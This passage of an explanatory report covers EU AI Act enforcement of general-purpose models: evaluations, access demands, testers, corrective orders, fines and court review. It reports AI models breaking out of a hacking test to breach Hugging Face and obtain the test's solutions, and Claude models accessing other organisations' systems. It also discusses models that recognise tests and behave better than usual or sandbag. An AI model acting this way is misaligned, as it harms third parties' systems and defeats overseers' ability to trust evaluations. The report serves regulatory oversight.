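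The second ground is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Office can do this without an alert and without first asking for documents. But this ground covers only models with systemic risk. If the panel warns about a model below the compute threshold, the Commission has to designate it before investigating on this ground, or else show that the provider's documents were not enough to assess compliance.

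The Office must consult the AI Board before any evaluation, but the Board cannot veto one. Article 92 does not mention a meeting, so the Office could presumably consult the members in writing. Uuk reports that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, so waiting for a meeting could delay an urgent evaluation by months.

Before requesting access, the Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other precautions. This can save time, because testers who know what the provider has already tried can concentrate on the gaps. The provider also learns from the dialogue that a test may be coming.

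The Commission then requests access. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing. The provider or its EU representative has to comply.

### How much access the Commission can demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, contains the detailed rules. The European Commission must issue a formal decision specifying what access it wants and the technical means of providing it. It can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a provider cannot offer a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons.

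The access must suit the aims of the evaluation. It can include:

- the programming interface (API) through which customers use the model;
- the source code and the model's weights (its parameters), with which testers can run or modify a copy themselves;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

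The Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026, and technology companies objected to the breadth of the list. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, called the access "clearly disproportionate". It argued that Article 92 treats APIs as the normal route and other means as additional. It also argued that the Commission should seek access to a model only as a last resort. The Act supports this second argument for compliance checks, which it allows only if the documents have proved insufficient. It sets no such condition for investigating systemic risk, and it expressly mentions source code. The adopted regulation keeps the full list.

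A dispute over logging was harder to resolve. The Commission can require a provider to switch off any logs that would record the Commission's tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports this power, because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt its model to them. CCIA Europe replied that providers need logs to detect intruders, and that Article 55 itself requires them to protect their models. It proposed controlled test environments with logging left on.

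CCIA Europe's point is strongest when testers can access the model's weights, since a thief using a tester's login could copy the model unnoticed. It matters much less when testers only send questions through an API. The adopted text allows the Commission to have logs disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so it could treat the two situations differently.

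Neither the Act nor the regulation specifies how long an evaluation should last. The Future of Life Institute wanted the length to depend on the model's complexity and risk, with the option of an extension. It also asked the Commission to publish a summary of the findings. The regulation does not require this, so the public might never learn the result of an evaluation that did not lead to further action.

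### What an evaluation would test

An evaluation could examine any of the Code of Practice's four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and manipulation. The European Commission also lists threats to fundamental rights. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice for outside technical help, describes how the Commission plans to test for these risks. Contractors and officials first hold workshops to work out how a harm could occur. They describe specific scenarios and set thresholds for unacceptable risk. The contractors then build tests for these scenarios, adapt existing public tests, and write a standard procedure for reporting the results.

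Evaluation methods differ by risk. For weapons, evaluators can run an "uplift study", which compares how well people perform with and without the model's help, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. For cyber offence, they can let the model attack copies of real software on an isolated network. To test for loss of control, they look for behaviour such as deceiving users or evading monitoring. For manipulation, they can measure whether conversations with the model change what people believe or do.

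Evaluators also need to know which version of the model they are testing. Testing a version without safeguards shows the full extent of what the model can do, while testing the version on sale shows how much risk remains with safeguards in place. The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to explicitly claim access to both. The regulation does not mention versions without safeguards, but if a company's employees can use one, the rule on employee-level access should cover it.

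A model that refuses a dangerous request may be unable to carry it out, or able but unwilling, so evaluators have to decide how to score refusals. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted them as successes at the task, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). This may overstate the model's abilities, but it avoids missing a dangerous one. An evaluator who counted refusals as failures could reach the opposite conclusion from the same transcripts.

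### Models that recognise tests

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes this as a growing problem for tests of deception and other behaviour that could lead to loss of control. A model might behave better than usual because it recognises a test. It might also deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

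A good test result can be much weaker evidence if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose the Office thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. Its test detects a misbehaving model 90% of the time and never flags a well-behaved one. If the model passes, the chance that it would misbehave falls to about 2%. Now suppose that a misbehaving model recognises the test four times out of five and then behaves well. The test detects it only 18% of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only from 20% to 17%.

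An evaluator who tests a model through an API sees only its answers, and so cannot easily tell whether it has recognised the test and is deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. METR, an American organisation that tests advanced models, acknowledged that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". The Future of Life Institute cites this as a reason for deeper access. With access to a model's reasoning and internal activity, evaluators can look for signs that it has recognised the test. They can also alter its internal state and see whether its behaviour changes.

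OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably, and reasoning that evaluators cannot trust is weak evidence of what a model would do. In its tender, the Commission also asks for tests that only it can see. Private tests keep developers from training a model on the questions, but a model might still recognise an unfamiliar test as artificial.

### Who could do the testing

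The safety unit has only around 36 people and other work to do, so it would need outside help for a large evaluation. The Commission put out a tender for such help in 2025, worth €9.08 million according to the EU AI Act Newsletter. Five of the six lots cover particular risks, and the sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

Several contract winners are known. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, is leading the consortium on weapons risks for three years, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group is working from January 2026 to the end of 2028 on sociotechnical risks, which arise from how AI affects people and institutions. The Irish Times (2026) found that METR, EquiStamp and the research organisation Epoch AI had also won contracts in late 2025.

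| Lot | Subject | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Unclear |
| 3 | Loss of control | Probably Epoch AI, which has a contract on this subject |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor for adversarial testing; lead unclear |
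| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Testing of AI agents | Unclear |

It is unclear which lot METR is working on. If the Commission spread the money evenly over six lots and three years, each lot would receive about €500,000 a year. That could pay for a small team to build tests and brief officials, but probably not for many large studies with human volunteers, which the contracts include only on request.

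An outsider can evaluate a company's model for the Commission only if appointed as an independent expert. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. CCIA Europe objected that panel members might evaluate a model after alerting the Office to it. Article 92 expressly allows panel members to be appointed, but the Commission could avoid this conflict by not choosing those who drafted the alert.

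Experts must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests, a requirement missing from the March draft. The Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider. It must also take into account contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The treatment of contracts matters for organisations like METR, which gained some of its experience by testing models with their developers' cooperation.

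The Commission has to balance evaluators' independence against a shortage of qualified people. Christoph notes that the pool of independent evaluators is even smaller than the Office's own safety unit. The Future of Life Institute proposed that the Commission ignore past ties to industry until August 2028, so that engineers could move from the companies into evaluation, and apply strict rules after that. It also wanted to ban evaluators from working for providers for a year after their appointment, because an expert hoping for a job might go easy on a company, but the regulation contains no such ban.

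Providers gained a right to raise concerns about an expert, as CCIA Europe had requested. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This high bar should make it hard for companies to delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another. CCIA Europe also worried that someone who tests several competitors' models could leak trade secrets. The regulation does not forbid this kind of testing, but it binds experts to confidentiality and to the same rules on cybersecurity and deleting data as public authorities.

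The Commission's Joint Research Centre can contribute technical staff and infrastructure. According to the Commission, two of the Centre's researchers and nine members of the AI Office co-wrote a 2026 article in the journal *Science* on how to keep AI risk evaluations proportionate. The article grew out of a workshop the Office held in April 2025.

Alessandro Abate, the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, supports its work on testing and evaluation. He specialises in the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. Verification means proving that a system stays within set limits, a stricter standard than observing that it did so in tests. The European Commission says his role also covers innovation and the adoption of AI. He has no power of his own to order an evaluation.

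### ENISA's voluntary access

On 10 September 2026, the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA also had access to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. Both companies provided this access voluntarily.

Anthropic announced in April that Mythos could outperform people at finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and limited access to selected organisations. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to have access. A Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

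Anthropic offered at the end of May to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for giving key organisations access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides then had to agree on secure arrangements at the European end. Until 30 June, a US export restriction also barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own staff outside the United States.

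According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA may use the model only for defence, such as finding weaknesses so that their owners can fix them. It does not have the newer Mythos 5.1. The terms for OpenAI's models are not public. Access to GPT-6 Astra came much faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents this testing as an early use of regulators' power under the AI Act. It attributes that power to Article 55, but that article sets out providers' duties. The power to evaluate models is in Article 92 and belongs to the Commission, not to ENISA, the cybersecurity agency. ENISA's tests could show how dangerous the models are in an attacker's hands, but a company that allows access only for defence has not agreed to be examined for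 compliance with the law.

Under voluntary access, a company can choose which version to provide and on what conditions. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which safeguards were active in ENISA's version, and those safeguards could change the results considerably. In an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission would choose the version and the tests, and could fine the company for refusing. Voluntary access does, however, avoid a formal procedure and a possible lawsuit. The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, developed with the Joint Research Centre and due by the end of 2026, which could shorten future negotiations.

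### Whether an Article 92 evaluation has begun

No report of an Article 92 evaluation had appeared by early December 2026. According to Cornelißen, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could carry out evaluations, but did not announce one. In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents. Uuk's account of that month's AI Board meeting lists many subjects but no consultation on an evaluation.

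The Commission does not have to announce an evaluation, so one could have begun in private. It seems more likely that the Office was waiting for the companies' answers. It needs those answers to show that the information is insufficient before it can evaluate a model for compliance.

### Proposals for stronger checks

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Such teams could follow a model during training and talk to its engineers daily, whereas the Code of Practice lets a company submit its safety report on the day of release. But Article 92 provides access for a particular evaluation with a stated purpose, and probably does not allow a permanent presence. The plan would therefore need the companies' consent or a change in the law.

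Stationing inspectors at companies would also require many more people. Three inspectors at each of five companies would require 15 people, about 40% of the current safety unit. Inspectors who spend years at one company might come to share its assumptions, although regular rotation would reduce this risk. The United States could also block inspectors' access to models. An EU team at Anthropic in June would have lost access to Mythos 5 under the export restriction.

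Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already promised a voluntary version of this idea, committing to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Days earlier, Anthropic had declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute pre-release access to Mythos 5.1. Martino Lena uses this reversal to argue that safety should not depend on a company's goodwill.

In an open letter to EU leaders in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on compute use and evaluation results. They also called for the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament supported the letter.

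The AI Office can verify a company's evaluation results more easily than its compute use, because Article 92 lets the Office repeat a sample of the company's tests. To check compute independently, the Office would need training records or data on the hardware used, which it cannot demand from a cloud company under Article 91. Industry could object that routine checks go beyond the Act, which lets authorities request only strictly necessary data. A modest programme of repeated tests, focused on the claims most important to a company's safety case, would be easier to defend.

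Martino Lena argues that more access would still leave many decisions hidden. Companies decide what counts as safe, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and these decisions can look purely technical. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company treated the model's underlying alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intend) as the main safeguard. More testing could not by itself show whether that risk was acceptable.

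Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, which the AI Office would maintain, of the points in a model's life at which such judgements arise. Providers would record what they decided at each point and on what principles. The Office could then compare companies and ask why some regularly differ from the rest. It would not have to set fixed safety standards, which Martino Lena thinks could be the wrong aim when the technology changes so quickly.

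A list of points to address could also lead companies to write standard paragraphs that reveal little, and a company that openly explained a reckless decision would still meet the requirement. The Code already requires signatories to justify the levels of risk they accept. The taxonomy would extend this to decisions the Code does not single out, such as how to score a refusal, and would make the answers easier to compare. Martino Lena wants to introduce it in the next revision of the Code, which is voluntary, so companies that have not signed, such as Meta, would not have to use it.

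## Corrective measures and fines

When an evaluation or a provider's answers reveal a problem, the Commission can order the provider to fix it or take the model off the EU market (Article 93 of the AI Act), or impose a fine (Article 101). No order or fine had become public by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its requests for information.

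### The three kinds of order

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may do three things "where necessary and appropriate":

1. It can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for example by publishing a missing summary of training data or appointing an EU representative.
2. It can tell a provider to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level.
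3. It can tell a provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it.

Article 93 uses the word "request" for all three measures, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before a request.

Ordering a provider to reduce a risk takes the most preparation, because the Office must first evaluate the model and find real evidence of danger. A warning from the scientific panel is not enough on its own to justify the order.

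Read literally, Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand an extra safeguard, but not before it can demand that a model be withdrawn from the market. The EU principle of proportionality partly makes up for this, because it obliges the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that will work. A withdrawal without an evaluation would be easiest to defend in an emergency, or against a provider that refused to cooperate.

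A model given away for free can still be subject to corrective measures, because "making available on the market" includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity, according to the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching further customers, while recall aims to get it back from those who already have it or to disable it. By analogy, a provider that withdraws a model would stop accepting new customers, and one that recalls it would also cut off existing ones. A restriction could be milder, such as limiting the model to vetted users.

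The Commission is not required to do any of this. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act expressly tasks the responsible authority with responding to a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, for instance through a recall. For general-purpose AI models, the Act leaves the response to the Commission's discretion.

### The missing Article 55

The Commission's power to order compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the four duties specific to models with systemic risk. The AI omnibus left this wording unchanged. Under this power, the Commission can order a provider to update outdated technical documentation, but not to carry out adversarial testing it has skipped or to improve poor protection against model theft.

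The Commission can still enforce Article 55 in other ways. Article 88 lets it enforce all of Chapter V, which includes Article 55. It can fine a provider for breaching the article, because the first ground for fines in Article 101 covers all "relevant provisions" of the Act. It can evaluate the model and then order the provider to reduce any risks the evaluation finds. It can also restrict the model's availability or accept binding commitments from the provider.

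The gap matters little for incident reports, since the Commission can demand the missing information under Article 91. It could matter more for security. Tests of a model's abilities show how dangerous a stolen copy would be, but not necessarily how well the company protects its servers. To order better security, the Commission would have to examine the infrastructure as part of an evaluation and then argue that the weakness is a systemic risk.

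The Act's preamble offers some support for a broader reading. According to the passage that Springlex reproduces, providers' obligations "should be enforceable" through requests for measures, with no exception for Article 55. But a preamble cannot add a power that the article leaves out, and the same passage links risk mitigation to "identified" systemic risks.

Lawmakers may have wanted the Commission to have test results before it could require a laboratory to adopt technical safeguards. That would not explain why they left out incident reporting, which needs no technical judgement, so the omission could equally be a drafting mistake. Either way, an evaluation or a fine would be legally safer for the Commission than a direct order to comply with Article 55.

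### Binding commitments

A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Suppose an evaluation finds that a model gives novices substantial help with making a virus. The provider offers to block the relevant requests within two weeks, pay for an outside test of the new safeguard, and report the results to the Office. The Commission could make these promises binding and close the case without ruling on whether the provider broke the law.

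Article 93 lets the Commission make a provider's commitments binding only for models with systemic risk, and only if the commitments address such a risk. If a company trained a smaller model on pirated books and promised to stop, the Commission could not make that promise binding under that article.

Christoph compares the mechanism to EU competition law, in which companies offer to change their behaviour to settle an investigation. He thinks it could achieve results without years of litigation if the Commission uses it early and openly, but warns that if the Office accepts vague assurances, providers will conclude that these are enough. Even when the promises are good, a settlement shows other companies only what one provider agreed to do, not what the law requires of them.

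The AI Act is unclear about whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaking its commitments. The Digital Services Act expressly allows a fine for breaching a binding commitment. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure the Commission has requested, but a provider could argue that a commitment it offered itself was not requested. The Commission's surest response would be to reopen the case and pursue the original breach, which its implementing regulation on evaluations and fines expressly allows when a provider does not respect its commitments. The Commission can also reopen a case if the provider gave it misleading information or the model's risks have changed significantly.

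The trade association CCIA Europe objected in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the draft would let the Commission reopen cases at any time and leave companies in permanent uncertainty. It wanted reopening to require significant new evidence. The final version lists reasons for reopening a case, which gives companies some guidance, but the word "including" before the list means that the Commission can reopen cases for other reasons.

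### Emergency measures

The implementing regulation also lets the European Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can, for example, prevent a provider from making a model available. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

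CCIA Europe argued that the power to order interim measures against models goes beyond the AI Act, which provides for such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create new powers. It added that blocking a model could disrupt many products built on it. The Future of Life Institute strongly supported the power because failures in a model can spread quickly to other companies and their users. It asked the Commission to state explicitly that interim measures can apply to models already on sale, and to allow them after proceedings have opened as well as before, but the adopted text does neither.

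CCIA Europe has a reasonable legal argument, because Article 101 authorises the Commission to regulate the procedure for fines, and blocking a model is more than procedure. But the dispute may have little practical effect, since Article 93 already lets the Commission restrict a model without an evaluation. An order under Article 93 is also easier to enforce with a fine, because Article 101 explicitly mentions Article 93 but not interim measures. A cautious Commission would therefore rely on Article 93 even in an emergency.

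CCIA Europe also complained that providers would have no right to be heard before an interim measure. Article 94 of the Act partly addresses this complaint by giving model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. These rights also apply to ordinary orders under Article 93.

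### Providers outside the EU

The Commission can address an order to a provider anywhere in the world, through the provider's EU representative if it has one. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach".

Enforcing the order is harder. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Commission can impose penalties for disobedience but needs national authorities for any physical coercion. Under the EU treaties, national courts enforce the Commission's fines, so a company with offices, bank accounts or paying customers in Europe has assets or income at risk. A company with none of these could refuse to pay, and American courts generally do not collect foreign fines. The Commission could then try to keep the model off the EU market, but Article 93 lets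 it give orders only to providers, so it would need others to persuade or compel the cloud companies and websites that distribute the model.

An order under Article 93 concerns the EU market, so a provider could in principle comply by cutting off only European customers. But a partial restriction can lead to a total withdrawal. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a US export restriction from June 2026 that covered Mythos 5 and Anthropic's public model Fable 5. The restriction barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A European order would be easier to follow because companies can identify most users' countries from their internet connections and billing addresses, although some users would disguise their location.

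The case also shows that regulators need a plan for ending a restriction. Anthropic restored access in stages after training a filter against the method people had used to bypass the models' safeguards. Perez finds that laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing on this step. Article 93 also does not specify what a provider must prove to bring a withdrawn model back, so the Commission would have to include the conditions in its order. Without them, European companies that built products on the model would not know whether to wait or switch to a competitor.

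### Models that people have already downloaded

Recall works best for a model that runs only on its provider's servers, because the provider can switch off access. It works badly for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The provider can delete the official download page, stop issuing updates and warn users, but it cannot retrieve or disable copies on other people's computers, and those people can share the files.

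CCIA Europe is right that some measures would be unworkable for open models. The Commission could still stop a provider from distributing new copies, so fewer people would get the model and it would be less convenient to use. It probably could not fine a provider for failing to carry out an impossible measure, because a fine requires fault. But it could fine the provider for releasing the model without a proper risk assessment.

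Corrective measures for an open model are most useful before release, because the Commission loses its most effective remedy once the weights are public. Early notification may give the Office months to ask questions and run tests. If the Office found that the provider had not assessed a serious danger, the Commission could try to postpone the release.

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping AI systems in only seven. Article 93 was the only one that applied to general-purpose models themselves. But even a closed model can keep causing harm after it leaves the EU market, because a company could go on running AI agents on American servers, and those agents could still reach computers in Europe.

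Perez also studied 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. In 632 of them, the AI could have been stopped, but only with a legal power or technology that did not yet exist. The legal power was missing in 506 of these cases, which supports giving regulators powers like those in Article 93. But in 30 of 35 cases involving autonomous systems, the technology was missing. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how often providers could not stop their agents, but it is still a reason to check that they can.

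### When the Commission can impose a fine

The European Commission's text of Article 101 lists four grounds for fining a provider of a general-purpose model:

- It broke the relevant provisions of the Act.
- It did not comply with a request for documents or information, or its answer was incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
- It did not carry out a measure the Commission requested under Article 93.
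- It did not give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

A provider can therefore receive a fine for obstructing an investigation even if its model is perfectly safe.

The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A mistake that a careful company could not have avoided should not lead to a fine, but ignorance of the law will rarely be an excuse. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company could not avoid a fine by showing that its lawyers had wrongly told it that its conduct was legal. That defence would probably fail for AI companies too. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to set up procedures for answering the Commission, including legal review and accuracy checks. Such procedures would make careless mistakes less likely and help show that any remaining mistake was not negligent.

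### The ceiling

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
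| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

The fixed amount can be a large share of a small company's revenue. For a start-up with an annual turnover of €20 million, it is three-quarters. The Act's separate rules on fines for AI systems limit fines for small and medium-sized companies to the lower of the two maximums, but Article 101 does not do this for model providers. The Commission must still keep fines proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to receive the maximum for a minor breach.

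The maximum fine for a fast-growing company can depend on the date of the decision. If the company's turnover rises from €5 billion to €20 billion in a year, waiting for the new accounts before deciding raises the maximum from €150 million to €600 million.

*EU AI Act unpacked 11*, by the law firm Freshfields, takes turnover to mean the whole corporate group's turnover. The maximum fine for a Google model would then depend on the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Christoph assumes the same when he puts Alphabet's maximum at more than €9 billion. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, so a subsidiary could contest this reading. But competition law usually uses group turnover, and counting only the provider's turnover would let a large company reduce its fines by placing its models in a subsidiary with little revenue.

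The Act provides no formula for setting a fine below the ceiling. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or the Code of Practice. A provider that signed the Code and generally kept its commitments could therefore receive a smaller fine.

### A common mistake about information requests

Article 101 lists failing to answer an information request and refusing access for an evaluation alongside breaches of the Act's main duties, and it caps fines for all of them at 3% of turnover or €15 million. Christoph's article in *Lawfare* wrongly gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for those two failures.

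The lower figures come from Article 99, which deals mostly with AI systems. They apply when a company gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority or to one of the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale. A chart in *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, shows this fine separately from the one for model providers.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, mistakenly applying a 1% ceiling instead of 3% would reduce the maximum fine for ignoring an information request from €300 million to €100 million. The higher ceiling gives companies a stronger reason to answer the Office's requests. It also reduces the incentive to hide a breach, because concealing it can lead to a fine as large as the one for the breach itself.

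### Comparison with other EU laws

The maximum fine for model providers is a smaller share of turnover than the highest fines allowed under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Law | Highest ceiling | Maximum at €200 million turnover | Maximum at €10 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 | 3% or €15 million | €15 million | €300 million |
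| GDPR | 4% or €20 million | €20 million | €400 million |
| DSA | 6% | €12 million | €600 million |

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover for misleading answers to information requests, three times the Digital Services Act's limit of 1%. Christoph notes that the Commission fines model providers directly, whereas national authorities enforce the GDPR, and differences between countries have slowed that enforcement.

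The DSA also lets the Commission penalise delay by charging a platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys certain decisions. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. The rules on models largely lack this power. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payment" in passing, but the Future of Life Institute noted that neither the Act nor the draft implementing regulation set out grounds, a procedure or a maximum. The final regulation mentions such payments in its rules on time limits but does not supply those details. The Commission would take a considerable legal risk by charging a model provider by the day, but it could instead impose a further fine if the provider continued to disobey.

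### The procedure for a fine

The Commission opens proceedings before it fines a provider, but it can request information, evaluate models and order measures before then. If it intends to impose a fine after investigating, it sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The draft regulation allowed only 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The Commission may extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires.

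The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. CCIA Europe wanted exceptions for complex technical cases, but did not get them. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

A provider can see the Commission's file once it has received the preliminary findings. The provider gets every document mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file unredacted, and they may not share it with the provider's staff. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from these outside experts too. Access also excludes the internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel.

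These rules protect rivals whose evidence is in the file, but they make some technical accusations harder to answer. The provider's own staff usually understand the model best, but they may have to rely on outside experts who cannot tell them everything. The experts can ask for a redacted version that the provider may read, but they have only a week to ask and must show that it is indispensable to the defence.

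The Commission generally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Investigative steps, such as an information request, restart the five years, but the total cannot normally exceed ten. If an infringement ends on 1 March 2027, the first deadline is 1 March 2032. A request sent on 1 March 2031 moves it to 1 March 2036, and no later step can move it beyond 1 March 2037. Time while the Commission's decision is before the EU courts does not count.

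If the Commission does not impose a fine, it closes the proceedings by decision. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must hear that company before closing the case. The Future of Life Institute also wanted a formal way for researchers and civil society groups to submit evidence, but the regulation does not include one.

### Review by the EU courts

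A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge therefore carries a small risk of a higher fine.

The courts have less power over an order to change or withdraw a model than over a fine. They can annul the order if the Commission lacked the power to issue it, made a serious factual or legal error, or denied the provider a fair hearing, but they cannot replace it with an order of their own.

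A lawsuit does not automatically suspend an order to withdraw a model. The provider has to ask a judge to suspend it and show that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. Lost revenue usually does not qualify. By contrast, a company challenging a fine can normally provide a bank guarantee instead of paying immediately. A final judgment on a withdrawal could take years, and by then the provider would probably have replaced the model, so the early ruling on suspension could matter more than the final judgment.

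## The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and the reach of the law

The AI Office's first major case concerns models from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had questioned both companies but had not opened formal proceedings against either. The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts much of what developers do with a model before they release it.

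### The July breaches

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company said it did not yet know which model had powered the agent (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had left a test of their hacking abilities and entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain the test's solutions. OpenAI was running the test without the safeguards that normally limit cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most powerful public model, and a more powerful unreleased model. The legal positions of the two models differ considerably.

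Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration in a test environment supplied by another organisation. It also mentioned a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August. During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

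The Hugging Face breach involved loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four main risks in the Code of Practice. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI called it a clear warning shot on both, The Next Web reported in *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

### When the Commission learned of the Hugging Face breach

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public.

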